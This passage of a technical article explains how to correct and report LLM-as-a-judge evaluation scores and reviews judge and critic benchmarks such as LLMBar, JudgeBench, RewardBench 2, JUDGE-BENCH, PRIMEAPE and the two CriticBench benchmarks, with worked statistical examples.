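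Teams need even more labels if they check the results as labels arrive and stop when they like them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used confidence intervals that stay valid however often the results are checked. It took about 1,970 human labels to measure how often a DeepSeek judge agreed with Chatbot Arena voters with an interval seven points wide. A sample whose size was fixed in advance would need at most 784.

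### Correcting a pass rate

The judge in the example passes 92% of answers when the experts pass 80%. If its error rates are known, one can work backwards from the first number to the second. Accepted answers come from two sources: good answers that the judge rightly accepts and bad ones that it wrongly accepts. Write *q* for the true pass rate, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate. Then

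observed rate = *q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × (1 − TNR)

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example, the formula gives (0.92 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.9625 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.17/0.2125 = 80%, which is the correct rate. If the judge then passes 94% of the answers from a new version of the assistant, the corrected rate is 0.19/0.2125, or about 89%, so a two-point improvement in the raw score becomes an improvement of more than nine points after correction.

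This is because the judge would give a system with only bad answers a score of 75% and one with only good answers 96.25%. The full range of true pass rates therefore maps onto 21.25 points of raw score, so a one-point difference in raw score corresponds to a difference of 1/0.2125 = 4.7 points in true pass rate. The raw score is also too high for any system whose true pass rate is below about 95%.

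The correction multiplies sampling error by the same factor. If the 94% comes from 1,000 answers, its margin of error is about 1.5 points before correction and 7 after. The judge's error rates are also estimated, from just 160 good and 40 bad answers. With all three sources of error included, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 16 points, so the new version's true pass rate could be anywhere from 74% to 100%. Grading a million answers with the judge would only cut the margin to 14 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels.

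The experts should instead label 200 of the new version's answers, which would give a margin of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge works better than using the same number of labels directly on the system under test. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

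### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new system as on the old one. Suppose the new version of the assistant is no better than the old, with a true pass rate of 80%, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge catches 15% of them instead of 25%. If the judge still passes 96.25% of good answers, it passes 0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 85% = 94% of all answers. The formula again converts that 94% to 89%, although the true rate is still 80%. It can't distinguish a better assistant from a more persuasive one, which matters because developers who train against a judge are quite likely to make the assistant more persuasive rather than better.

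Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. Scored against those answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded a tie.

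The correction went wrong because of the formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Any mismatch in error rates biases the estimate, and dividing by J multiplies that bias by 1/J. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

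The problem was harder to spot on maths questions from the same exam. The judge's J looked acceptable for both models, and the difference between the two values could have been chance. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind and ruled out a tie.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on the system under test and subtracts it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the method as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one.

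Suppose the 200 allergy answers were a random sample from the original assistant, and the judge has also graded 10,000 more of its answers, passing 93%. On the labelled sample, the judge passed 92% and the experts passed 80%, so the judge's pass rate was 12 points too high. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is therefore 93 − 12 = 81%. This correction works whatever the reason for the judge's leniency, as long as the labelled sample is random and comes from the same system.

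If the judge is poor, though, its verdicts add noise. In the example, the experts' labels alone give a margin of 5.5 points, and adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts widens it to about 5.7. A refinement called PPI++ corrects for this by weighting the judge. It starts from the experts' 80% and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large and small samples. The best fraction here is a little under a half, which gives an estimate of about 80.5%, with a margin of 5.3. This judge's verdicts, however many there are, improve the estimate about as much as 22 extra expert labels would. A better judge would get a larger weight and replace more expert labels, while a useless one would get a weight near zero and would not widen the margin.

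Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference goes wrong if the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the system being tested. If the labelled set were deliberately made half bad, the judge in the example would overestimate the share of good answers in it by 36 points. Subtracting that from 92% would give 56%, when the truth is 80%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 80%, but Fiedler objects to it because a judge's error rates may differ from one system to another.

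Both are right, and the choice depends on where the labels come from. A team that can have experts label a random sample of the new system's answers should use PPI++, because Lee's objection then doesn't apply. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5. A team with only an old labelled set has to use the Rogan–Gladen formula and assume the judge's error rates haven't changed, which it can't check without new labels.

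### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone publishing results from a judge. A paper should state whether its scores are raw or corrected and by which method, how many expert labels it used, and whether those labels came from the systems being compared. It should report both of the judge's accuracy rates and J, with intervals, and explain what the intervals cover. If it compares systems, it should also report how much J differs between them. When these checks look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

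For the new allergy assistant, such a report would give a raw pass rate of 94% and a corrected rate of 89%, with an interval of 74% to 100%. It would also give the true negative rate of 25% on 40 answers and the J of 0.21 (0.08 to 0.35), and note that all the labels came from the previous version. Few readers would conclude from this that the new version is better, but they might if the report gave only the rise in the raw pass rate to 94%.

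He and colleagues would add a human baseline, calculated the same way as the judge's score and broken down by how much the raters disagreed.

### Judges that match the majority but not the split

The methods so far treat the label as settled. When experts legitimately differ, it may matter whether the judge's confidence reflects their disagreement. If 60 of 100 dietitians accept an answer, one judge might give it a 60% chance of being acceptable and another might give it 99%. Both match the majority, so an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them, but only the first judge's estimate would prompt anyone to get a second opinion.

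Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, measured this gap on 14 sets of human ratings. They compared the probability a judge assigned to each possible rating with the share of people who gave it, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 0.83 (no overlap). The main judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.565, which is about the distance between a judge that is certain an answer passes and a panel where two-thirds reject it.

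The best method for recalibrating the judge's output probabilities on human ratings lowered the average to 0.377. Lyu and colleagues' own technique, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it processes the item, reached 0.352. Retraining the judge to match the spread of ratings, the approach of *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), did better still but changed far more of the model. All of these methods need several human ratings per item, and what a judge learns on one task transfers poorly to another. The four judges were also small and fairly old, so the gap may be a different size for the best current models.

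Disagreement between larger judges is some sign that people will disagree too. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual judges agreed with people on whether an answer was right with a kappa of about 0.8, close to the level between two people. When two judges disagreed, the human raters also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models in text-labelling studies also disagreed more with each other on the texts that people disagreed about.

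Running two judges is therefore a cheap way to choose which answers an expert should look at first. But their agreement is weak evidence that an answer needs no expert review, because the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

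## Benchmarks that score a judge's verdicts

A team that has no expert labels yet can look up how a judge scored against labels that someone else collected. A verdict benchmark supplies the items (usually a question with two answers), the labels and a metric. The labels matter most, and they may come from the benchmark's creators, an answer key, other language models, paid annotators or, less often, people qualified in the field.

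### LLMBar: one answer only looks better

LLMBar tests whether a judge picks the answer that follows the instruction when the other answer is better presented. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) assembled its 419 pairs of answers in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data, editing or discarding examples until one answer in each pair was clearly better. The other 319 are deliberately misleading. In the largest group of these, each pair starts from two similar instructions. A weak model answers the first, a stronger model or a person answers the second, and the judge sees both answers under the first instruction. The second answer tends to read better, but it doesn't follow that instruction.

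To keep only hard pairs, the team ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each misleading candidate in both orders, dropped it if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand. Two authors who had not curated the pairs agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. The paper compares this with 63% for MT-Bench, which is a little unfair because that figure includes ties and LLMBar has none. Without ties, the MT-Bench figure is 81%. The remaining gap is expected, because LLMBar tests whether an answer followed an instruction rather than which answer people like.

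GPT-4 judged 73.1% of the misleading pairs correctly with a plain prompt, and 82.8% when the prompt gave general rules and asked it to write its own criteria and its own answer first. With the second prompt, it got 96.0% on the natural pairs. When GPT-4 had the rules but also reasoned aloud before its verdict, its accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that this reasoning often favoured the more polished answer. ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because the filter had removed the pairs it got right.

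### Asking in both orders

LLMBar shows the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averages the two results. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. A judge that guesses at random each time would therefore score about 50% under LLMBar's rule and 25% under JudgeBench's.

Answer B is correct in the allergy question from the first section. A judge could choose between the two answers by tossing a coin every time it sees the pair.

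| Verdict with A shown first | Verdict with B shown first | Probability | Averaged score | Score if both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | A | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | | | 50% | 25% |

A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first also averages 50%, but it scores 0% under the stricter rule, which is the main reason to use that rule. The rule does not lower the score of every uninformed judge. One that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it scores 50% under either rule if length is unrelated to correctness.

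### JudgeBench: one answer is objectively correct

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses hard questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition maths and coding contests. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The team kept questions that GPT-4o got right on only some attempts, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, the judge can't rely on differences in style. A second model re-marked the answers, and the team dropped those where it disagreed with the program. These disagreements turned out to be formatting problems. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

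The judge scores a point if it is right in both orders, or right in one and undecided in the other. GPT-4o got 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a better one. The best judge in the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, got 80.9%.

A judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, or 33% if it also picked "tie" a third of the time, so 50% is the wrong baseline for Tan and colleagues' claim that the plain GPT-4o result is no better than random guessing. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored exactly 50.0%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that it changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. If that was also true in the original test, it was right both times on 50% of pairs, wrong both times on 12% and split on the rest. A single reading would then be right on 50 + 19 = 69% of pairs, and Norman's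 team measured 68%. The two teams used different prompts, so the close match is partly luck, but GPT-4o-mini did better than random guessing. On these figures, it was right about four times out of five when it gave the same verdict in both orders.

Some models trained specifically to judge scored as low as 13%. That mostly points to ties or to verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, since a judge that knew nothing but chose consistently would score about 50%.

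JudgeBench also suggests that a model's ability to detect errors is related to its ability to solve the questions itself. Tan's team asked four models to solve the questions, and their overall solving and judging scores were close (54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o, 64.6% and 64.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The scores differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct program only 64% of the time, while GPT-4o judged maths better than it solved it. There are only 42 coding and 56 maths questions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. But if judging ability mostly follows solving ability, a judge's good score on contest maths is weak evidence that it can judge answers about contract law.

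Judges also do badly on mistakes they would make themselves. When the team built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude's answers, Claude's score as a judge dropped from 64% to 45%. Claude's answers were harder for other judges too, so not all of the drop is due to Claude judging its own mistakes.

The newest scores are much higher. In Norman's tests in March and April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.6%. These tests used one verdict per pair, which is an easier rule, so the scores are not comparable with o3-mini's 80.9%. But the newer models did improve on GPT-4o, which got 66.7% under the same rule.

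### RewardBench 2: six kinds of label

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed for reward models, which are trained to score an answer with a single number for use in reinforcement learning, but it can also test ordinary judge models. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

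| Domain | Prompts | What decides the label | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 61.9% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a check by hand | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | Bad answers come from an altered prompt | 80.5% |
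| Ties | 102 | The authors, by hand | 81.1% |

The ties domain has questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 ties prompts together count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

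The factuality labels are the weakest part of the benchmark. They cover a quarter of the prompts and, apart from spot checks, come from two language models, so a judge's score on those prompts measures its agreement with those models. If the judge and both models marked "whey is safe for a child with a milk allergy" as true, the benchmark would count the judge's verdict as correct.

In 2025 the top score was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a small specialised reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on pairs of answers, because picking the best of four requires ranking the good answer above each of three bad ones. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that was right on 94% of pairs would be right on only 83% of sets of four (0.94³). In practice mistakes cluster on hard prompts, so the true figure would probably be higher.

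Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use, which few benchmark builders do. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. But when they used 17 reward models to train a language model, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, and high scorers built on a different base model from the one in training often didn't help at all. The problem was worse with the original *RewardBench* (2024). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training.

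### JUDGE-BENCH: human ratings from 20 datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which is a different benchmark from JudgeBench. It contains more than 70,000 rated items from 20 existing datasets, covering areas including translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning and toxicity. Models received the human raters' original instructions where these were still available. The benchmark measures agreement with the human ratings using Cohen's kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded scores.

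GPT-4o, among the best of 11 judges, averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, but its kappa varied widely between datasets. It was 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs and 0.72 on whether a summary was faithful to its article, close to the 0.74 that a single human rater reached against the pooled human labels. On the medical safety set, where annotators sorted health questions by severity and answers by risk, it was 0.01. The models date from 2024. The low medical score may partly reflect refusals, because judges often explained themselves instead of choosing a category, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid replies with random labels.

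On graded ratings, every judge correlated better with lay raters than with experts. This result is suggestive, but the tasks differed. Experts mostly rated things like translations and chains of reasoning, while lay raters rated news summaries and whether a reply sounded plausible in a conversation. One set of chatbot replies, rated for safety, has expert and crowd labels on the same items. GPT-4o's kappa on that set was −0.20 with experts and −0.22 with crowd workers, which is slightly worse than chance with both and shows no real gap. The experts in these datasets were also mainly translators, linguists and researchers, so even good average agreement with them would be weak evidence of agreement with a dietitian.

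### PRIMEAPE: seven languages and five criteria

The newest of these benchmarks is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026). It pairs up answers from five models to each of 243 instructions, giving 2,205 comparisons, of which 1,242 are in English and between 86 and 200 are in each of French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice in writing. The 15 annotators at Toloka, a data-labelling company, were experienced and had native or near-native command of the language. They were not subject experts, and the team preferred instructions that didn't require subject expertise.

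Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the twelve judges, with 68.8% accuracy. A baseline that ignores the answers and always gives the most common label gets 66.0%. The judges' accuracy is so low because annotators chose "tie" on 95% of safety comparisons and 72% of truthfulness comparisons, while the judges often picked a winner. On safety in Yoruba, three judges were right only 6% of the time for this reason. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore rank judges by macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies each of the three labels and averages the three results equally, so a judge that always answers "tie" scores low. Gemini's macro-F1 was 49.4 and the baseline's was 28.3.

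Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators. They called 95% of French pairs a tie on naturalness but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. This gap more likely reflects how a few annotators in each language defined a tie than a real difference that large between French and Hindi answers. Only one annotator labeled each pair, and a colleague or the project lead then reviewed the label, so there is no figure for how often two annotators would agree. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave a verdict that differed from the annotator's. In most of those, the judges picked a winner and the annotator called a tie.

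PRIMEAPE also shows that a ranking of judges can change with the wording of the prompt. The same judge came first under all three wordings in only four of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older or smaller models, so the scores don't cover the strongest judges of late 2026.

### Which benchmarks still separate judges

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the first RewardBench. On MT-Bench, with ties left out, the judges agreed with the human raters 79% to 85% of the time. GPT-4 had already reached 85% in 2023. Agreement has barely risen in the three years since, probably because the raters' own inconsistency limits how high it can go.

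The kappas on MT-Bench are far lower than the agreement percentages, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51. The paper emphasizes this gap and attributes it to chance agreement, but a more likely reason is that the percentages leave out the items people called ties and the kappas include them. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because with three equally likely labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

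RewardBench is now too easy, even though its items include misleading pairs from LLMBar, which GPT-4 struggled with in 2023. Fifteen of the 21 judges scored above 90%, and the eight highest kappas are between 0.87 and 0.90. JudgeBench scores still range from 64.5% to 96.4%, so it is useful for ruling out a weak or cheap judge, but it can no longer rank the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by about three pairs out of 350, but the margin of error at that level is about two points, or seven pairs, and Opus has the higher kappa.

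### Does a high rank predict agreement with experts?

Benchmarks with similar labels rank judges similarly. Computed from the kappas in Norman's paper, the rank correlation is about 0.9 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the disagreement between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is noise, since the MT-Bench scores are so close together, but a judge can also be good at predicting what people like without being good at finding errors.

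Conversely, MiniMax's M2.7 came seventeenth on MT-Bench but fifth on JudgeBench. Datasets also differ in which kind of answer is labeled as better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the wordier answer tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another, so no judge with a fixed preference for longer or shorter answers can do well on both. Across 17 datasets, their 21 judges matched the labels 66% of the time on average.

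There is little evidence on whether judges that rank higher on benchmarks agree more with professionals, and what exists isn't encouraging. *PRBench* (2025) had pairs of experts and several judge models mark answers to 101 professional tasks against rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535, and the experts with each other at 0.589. But Haiku scores higher than GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench (83% to 75%) and RewardBench (94% to 91%), so a team choosing between the two by benchmark would have picked the judge that agreed less with the experts. This is one reversal between two models, and marking against a rubric is a different task from comparing two answers, so it doesn't prove that the benchmarks mislead in general.

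*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a similar result. Its team ran five judges on 6,853 rubric decisions made by physicians, who marked 77% of the criteria as met. The judge the team chose came within four percentage points of that rate, while GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 points lower than the physicians'. Stronger commercial models generally matched the physicians' rate less closely. The team also compared the judges' true negative rates.

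A JudgeBench score above 90% is good evidence that a judge can find a wrong answer to an exam question, and a high score on public votes is evidence that it shares the voters' taste. A hospital can't infer from either score whether the judge would agree with its clinicians. Benchmarks are still a cheap way to draw up a shortlist. A sensible next step is to compare the candidates with experts in the field, as *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, did. Three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area, and the team compared three leading models' scores with theirs. It chose Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores were closest to the experts'.

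## Testing whether a critic finds the error: the two benchmarks named CriticBench

In most verdict benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two answers. But often there is only one answer, and a critic has to find and explain any mistake in it.

Two benchmarks named CriticBench test whether a critic finds the error. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, built mostly at Google. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other, built mostly at Tsinghua University. The teams have no members in common, and their scores aren't comparable because the Google benchmark uses accuracy and the Tsinghua one uses F1. Readers therefore need to know which benchmark a CriticBench score comes from.

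In both benchmarks, the critic sees a question and one answer, usually writes an analysis, and then gives a verdict of right or wrong. Only the verdict counts towards the score.

### From 780,000 answers to 3,234

Luo and colleagues wanted a benchmark that needed almost no human labelling, so they used questions that a program can mark. These came from GSM8K (school maths word problems), HumanEval (164 short Python tasks) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions). Google's PaLM 2, in several sizes, answered each maths and TruthfulQA question 64 times and each coding task 100 times, which produced 780,000 usable answers.

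Most of these would make poor test items, because even a weak critic can reject an absurd answer. For each question and model, the team kept one right answer and one "convincing" wrong one. In maths and TruthfulQA, this was the wrong answer the model gave most often. For example, if 50 of 100 attempts are right, 40 give one wrong answer and 10 give another, the convincing wrong answer comes from the 40. The team also favoured answers with longer reasoning in these two areas. For code, it chose a program that failed at least one automatic check but passed as many of the others as possible. These steps cut the pool to about 15,000.

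The last step removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model that had answered them. It used a measure called the correctness rate:

correctness rate = number of correct answers / number of times the most common wrong answer appears

Above 1, a majority vote among the model's attempts gives the right answer, and below 1 it gives a wrong one. The team kept maths questions with a rate between 0.35 and 1.41 and TruthfulQA questions between 0.35 and 2.83. For code, it used the ratio of right to wrong programs and dropped only the tasks above 1, since there were so few to start with. The code items are therefore harder than the rest. (Oddly, all three sample items in the paper's appendix are above these limits, one of them with a rate of 16. They may come from the pool before the final cut.)

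This left 1,136 maths items, 1,082 code items and 1,016 from TruthfulQA. Exactly half the answers in each group are wrong, so a critic that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, gets 50%.

A second measure, the certainty score, doesn't require knowing the right answer:

certainty = −log₂(count of the second most common answer / count of the most common answer)

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its examples fit base 2. A score of 0 means the top two answers are tied, 1 means the top answer is twice as common as the runner-up, and 2 means four times as common.

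### The price of a razor

In one of the maths questions, Heather buys two packs of razors. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, but the second pack is free and she has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the price per razor in cents. She pays $4 − $2 = $2 for eight razors, so the answer is 25. The largest PaLM 2 model counted both packs at full price, calculated 2 × $4 − $2 = $6, divided by eight, and answered 75.

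Luo and colleagues give this question a correctness rate of 0.93 and a certainty score of 0.11, which means that the wrong answer narrowly wins the vote. For example, 27 of the 64 attempts might have given the wrong answer of 75 cents and 25 the correct answer of 25 cents, with the other 12 scattered. The correctness rate would then be 25/27 = 0.93, and the certainty score would be −log₂(25/27) = 0.11. (A natural logarithm would give 0.08.)

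The same model then checked the answer of 75. It pointed out that the second pack was free, worked out the correct price of 25 cents, and ended with the verdict "incorrect". The critique is good apart from its first sentence, which credits the student with getting the total cost right. But the benchmark scored only the final word, so the critique would have received the same mark if the model had wrongly blamed the student for forgetting the coupon.

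### What Google found about size, self-critique and uncertainty

All the medium-sized and smaller models in the PaLM 2, LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families scored close to 50%. Only the largest PaLM 2 did clearly better among these families, on maths and TruthfulQA but not on code, where it scored 54.1%. Luo and colleagues note that even expert programmers find it hard to judge code without running it.

The team was especially interested in self-critique, where a model checks its own answers, because a model that could do this well might improve without human help. Larger PaLM 2 models were better at self-critique on maths, but on TruthfulQA every size did about as well as guessing. The paper's explanation is that rechecking an answer can reveal a slip in arithmetic but not a false belief. If a model has learned the false claim that whey is safe for a child with a milk allergy, it will probably repeat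 the mistake when it checks its answer.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a later study of chemistry questions, supports this. Models drafted an answer, wrote and answered questions to test their own claims, and then revised the draft. After an adjustment for formatting, 29.5% of their answers about formation energy were wrong, compared with 31.3% without the checking, which the paper reports as no improvement. The models could not look up reference values.

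PaLM 2 would probably have done better at self-critique on a random sample of its own answers than it did on this benchmark. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which its attempts were split, then showed it the wrong answer it gave most often. They also tested critics on questions without this filter and found that accuracy rose with the certainty score.

Even weak self-critique helped slightly. When a maths question had a low certainty score, the team discarded the attempts the model judged wrong, then took a majority vote among the rest. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4.

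Results since then are mixed. In *RealCritic* (2025), critiquing and revising its own solutions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across eight sets of questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only model tested that improved. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, flagged another model's flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time and its own 17.3% of the time. That could be a bias towards its own work, but QwQ's mistakes may also be harder for any critic to spot. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models become much more accurate at checking their own work when trained to do it.

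### The Tsinghua benchmark: answer, critique, correct

Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 existing datasets covering mathematical, commonsense, symbolic, code and algorithmic reasoning. The symbolic questions involve reading tables, describing the positions of coloured objects and working out dates. The algorithmic questions require close attention to detail in tasks such as counting objects or repeating a phrase while dropping certain words on every other repeat. Eight models, from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna up to GPT-4, gave 3,825 answers, of which 51.6% were wrong.

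Each model tested answers the question itself (generation), judges the stored answer (critique), and then uses its own critique to improve that answer (correction). The benchmark scores generation and correction by accuracy, and critique by F1.

Most models corrected answers poorly. Since 48.4% of the stored answers were already right, a model that changed none of them would score 48.4%. Only four of the 15 general-purpose models given worked examples in the prompt beat that. GPT-4 scored 70.0% when correcting the stored answers, which was lower than the 74.3% it scored when answering the questions from scratch. When the prompt identified the wrong answers, so that GPT-4 revised only those, it scored 74.8%.

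Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to be better critics, and Lin and colleagues describe the relationship as linear. However, some models answered a question correctly and still misjudged someone else's answer to it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, also found that the two abilities were related but that a model could be good at one and weak at the other.

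The gap between answering and critiquing can be very large when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdict on 95.3% of its critiques. That figure may overstate GPT-3.5 Turbo's skill as a critic, because GPT-5.4's verdicts are used as the ground truth and raw agreement can be high when most verdicts are the same.

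### Why flagging everything scores 68

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, which is the same as the true negative rate used earlier for the allergy answers. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the answers, 51.6% are wrong, so a critic that flags half of them at random has a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 50%. Its F1 is 50.8, the paper's baseline for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.0 with worked examples in the prompt.

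The coin-flip baseline is too low, because a critic that flags every answer has the same precision but a recall of 100%, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.516 × 1 / 1.516, or 68.1. Only two of the 17 models beat that score. GPT-4 did so with all three prompts, and GPT-3.5 did so with one, scoring 69.9.

The next table compares these two useless critics with a hypothetical one that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The last column shows balanced F1, an alternative measure that replaces precision with the share of right answers the critic accepts.

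| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 51.6% | 50% | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Flags everything | 51.6% | 100% | 68.1 | 0 |
| Flags 60% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones | 76.2% | 60% | 67.1 | 68.6 |

F1 can rank a critic that flags every answer as wrong above one that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Balanced F1 ranks the two correctly because it also measures whether a critic accepts right answers, which a critic that flags everything never does.

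The same problem makes a moderate F1 score hard to interpret. The smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 60.5 with one prompt, nearly ten points above the paper's baseline. The model might have detected some errors, but a critic that flagged 73% of answers at random would get the same score.

F1 also exaggerates the differences between kinds of task. The invented critic above is equally good at maths and algorithmic items, but it would score 70.6 on the maths items, where 66% of answers are wrong, and 60.4 on the algorithmic items, where 34% are wrong. The next table gives the actual results when the prompt includes worked examples. It also gives the score a critic would get by flagging every answer as wrong, calculated from the share of wrong answers.

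| Kind of reasoning | Items | Wrong answers | GPT-4 | Next best model | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1,304 | 66% | 92.6 | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | 44% | 71.6 | 63.0 | 61.1 |
| Symbolic | 646 | 35% | 90.8 | 64.5 | 51.3 |
| Code | 464 | 63% | 91.4 | 73.1 | 77.2 |
| Algorithmic | 282 | 34% | 63.5 | 50.3 | 50.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models are weaker critics on algorithmic tasks than on maths or code. This is probably true of GPT-4, since a 29-point gap is too big for the metric alone to explain. GPT-4 also answered 94.7% of the algorithmic questions correctly, so it could do these tasks much better than it could check them. The conclusion is doubtful for the other models, because the best of them scores four to eight points below what a critic would get by flagging every answer on maths and code, but less than one point below it on algorithmic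 tasks.

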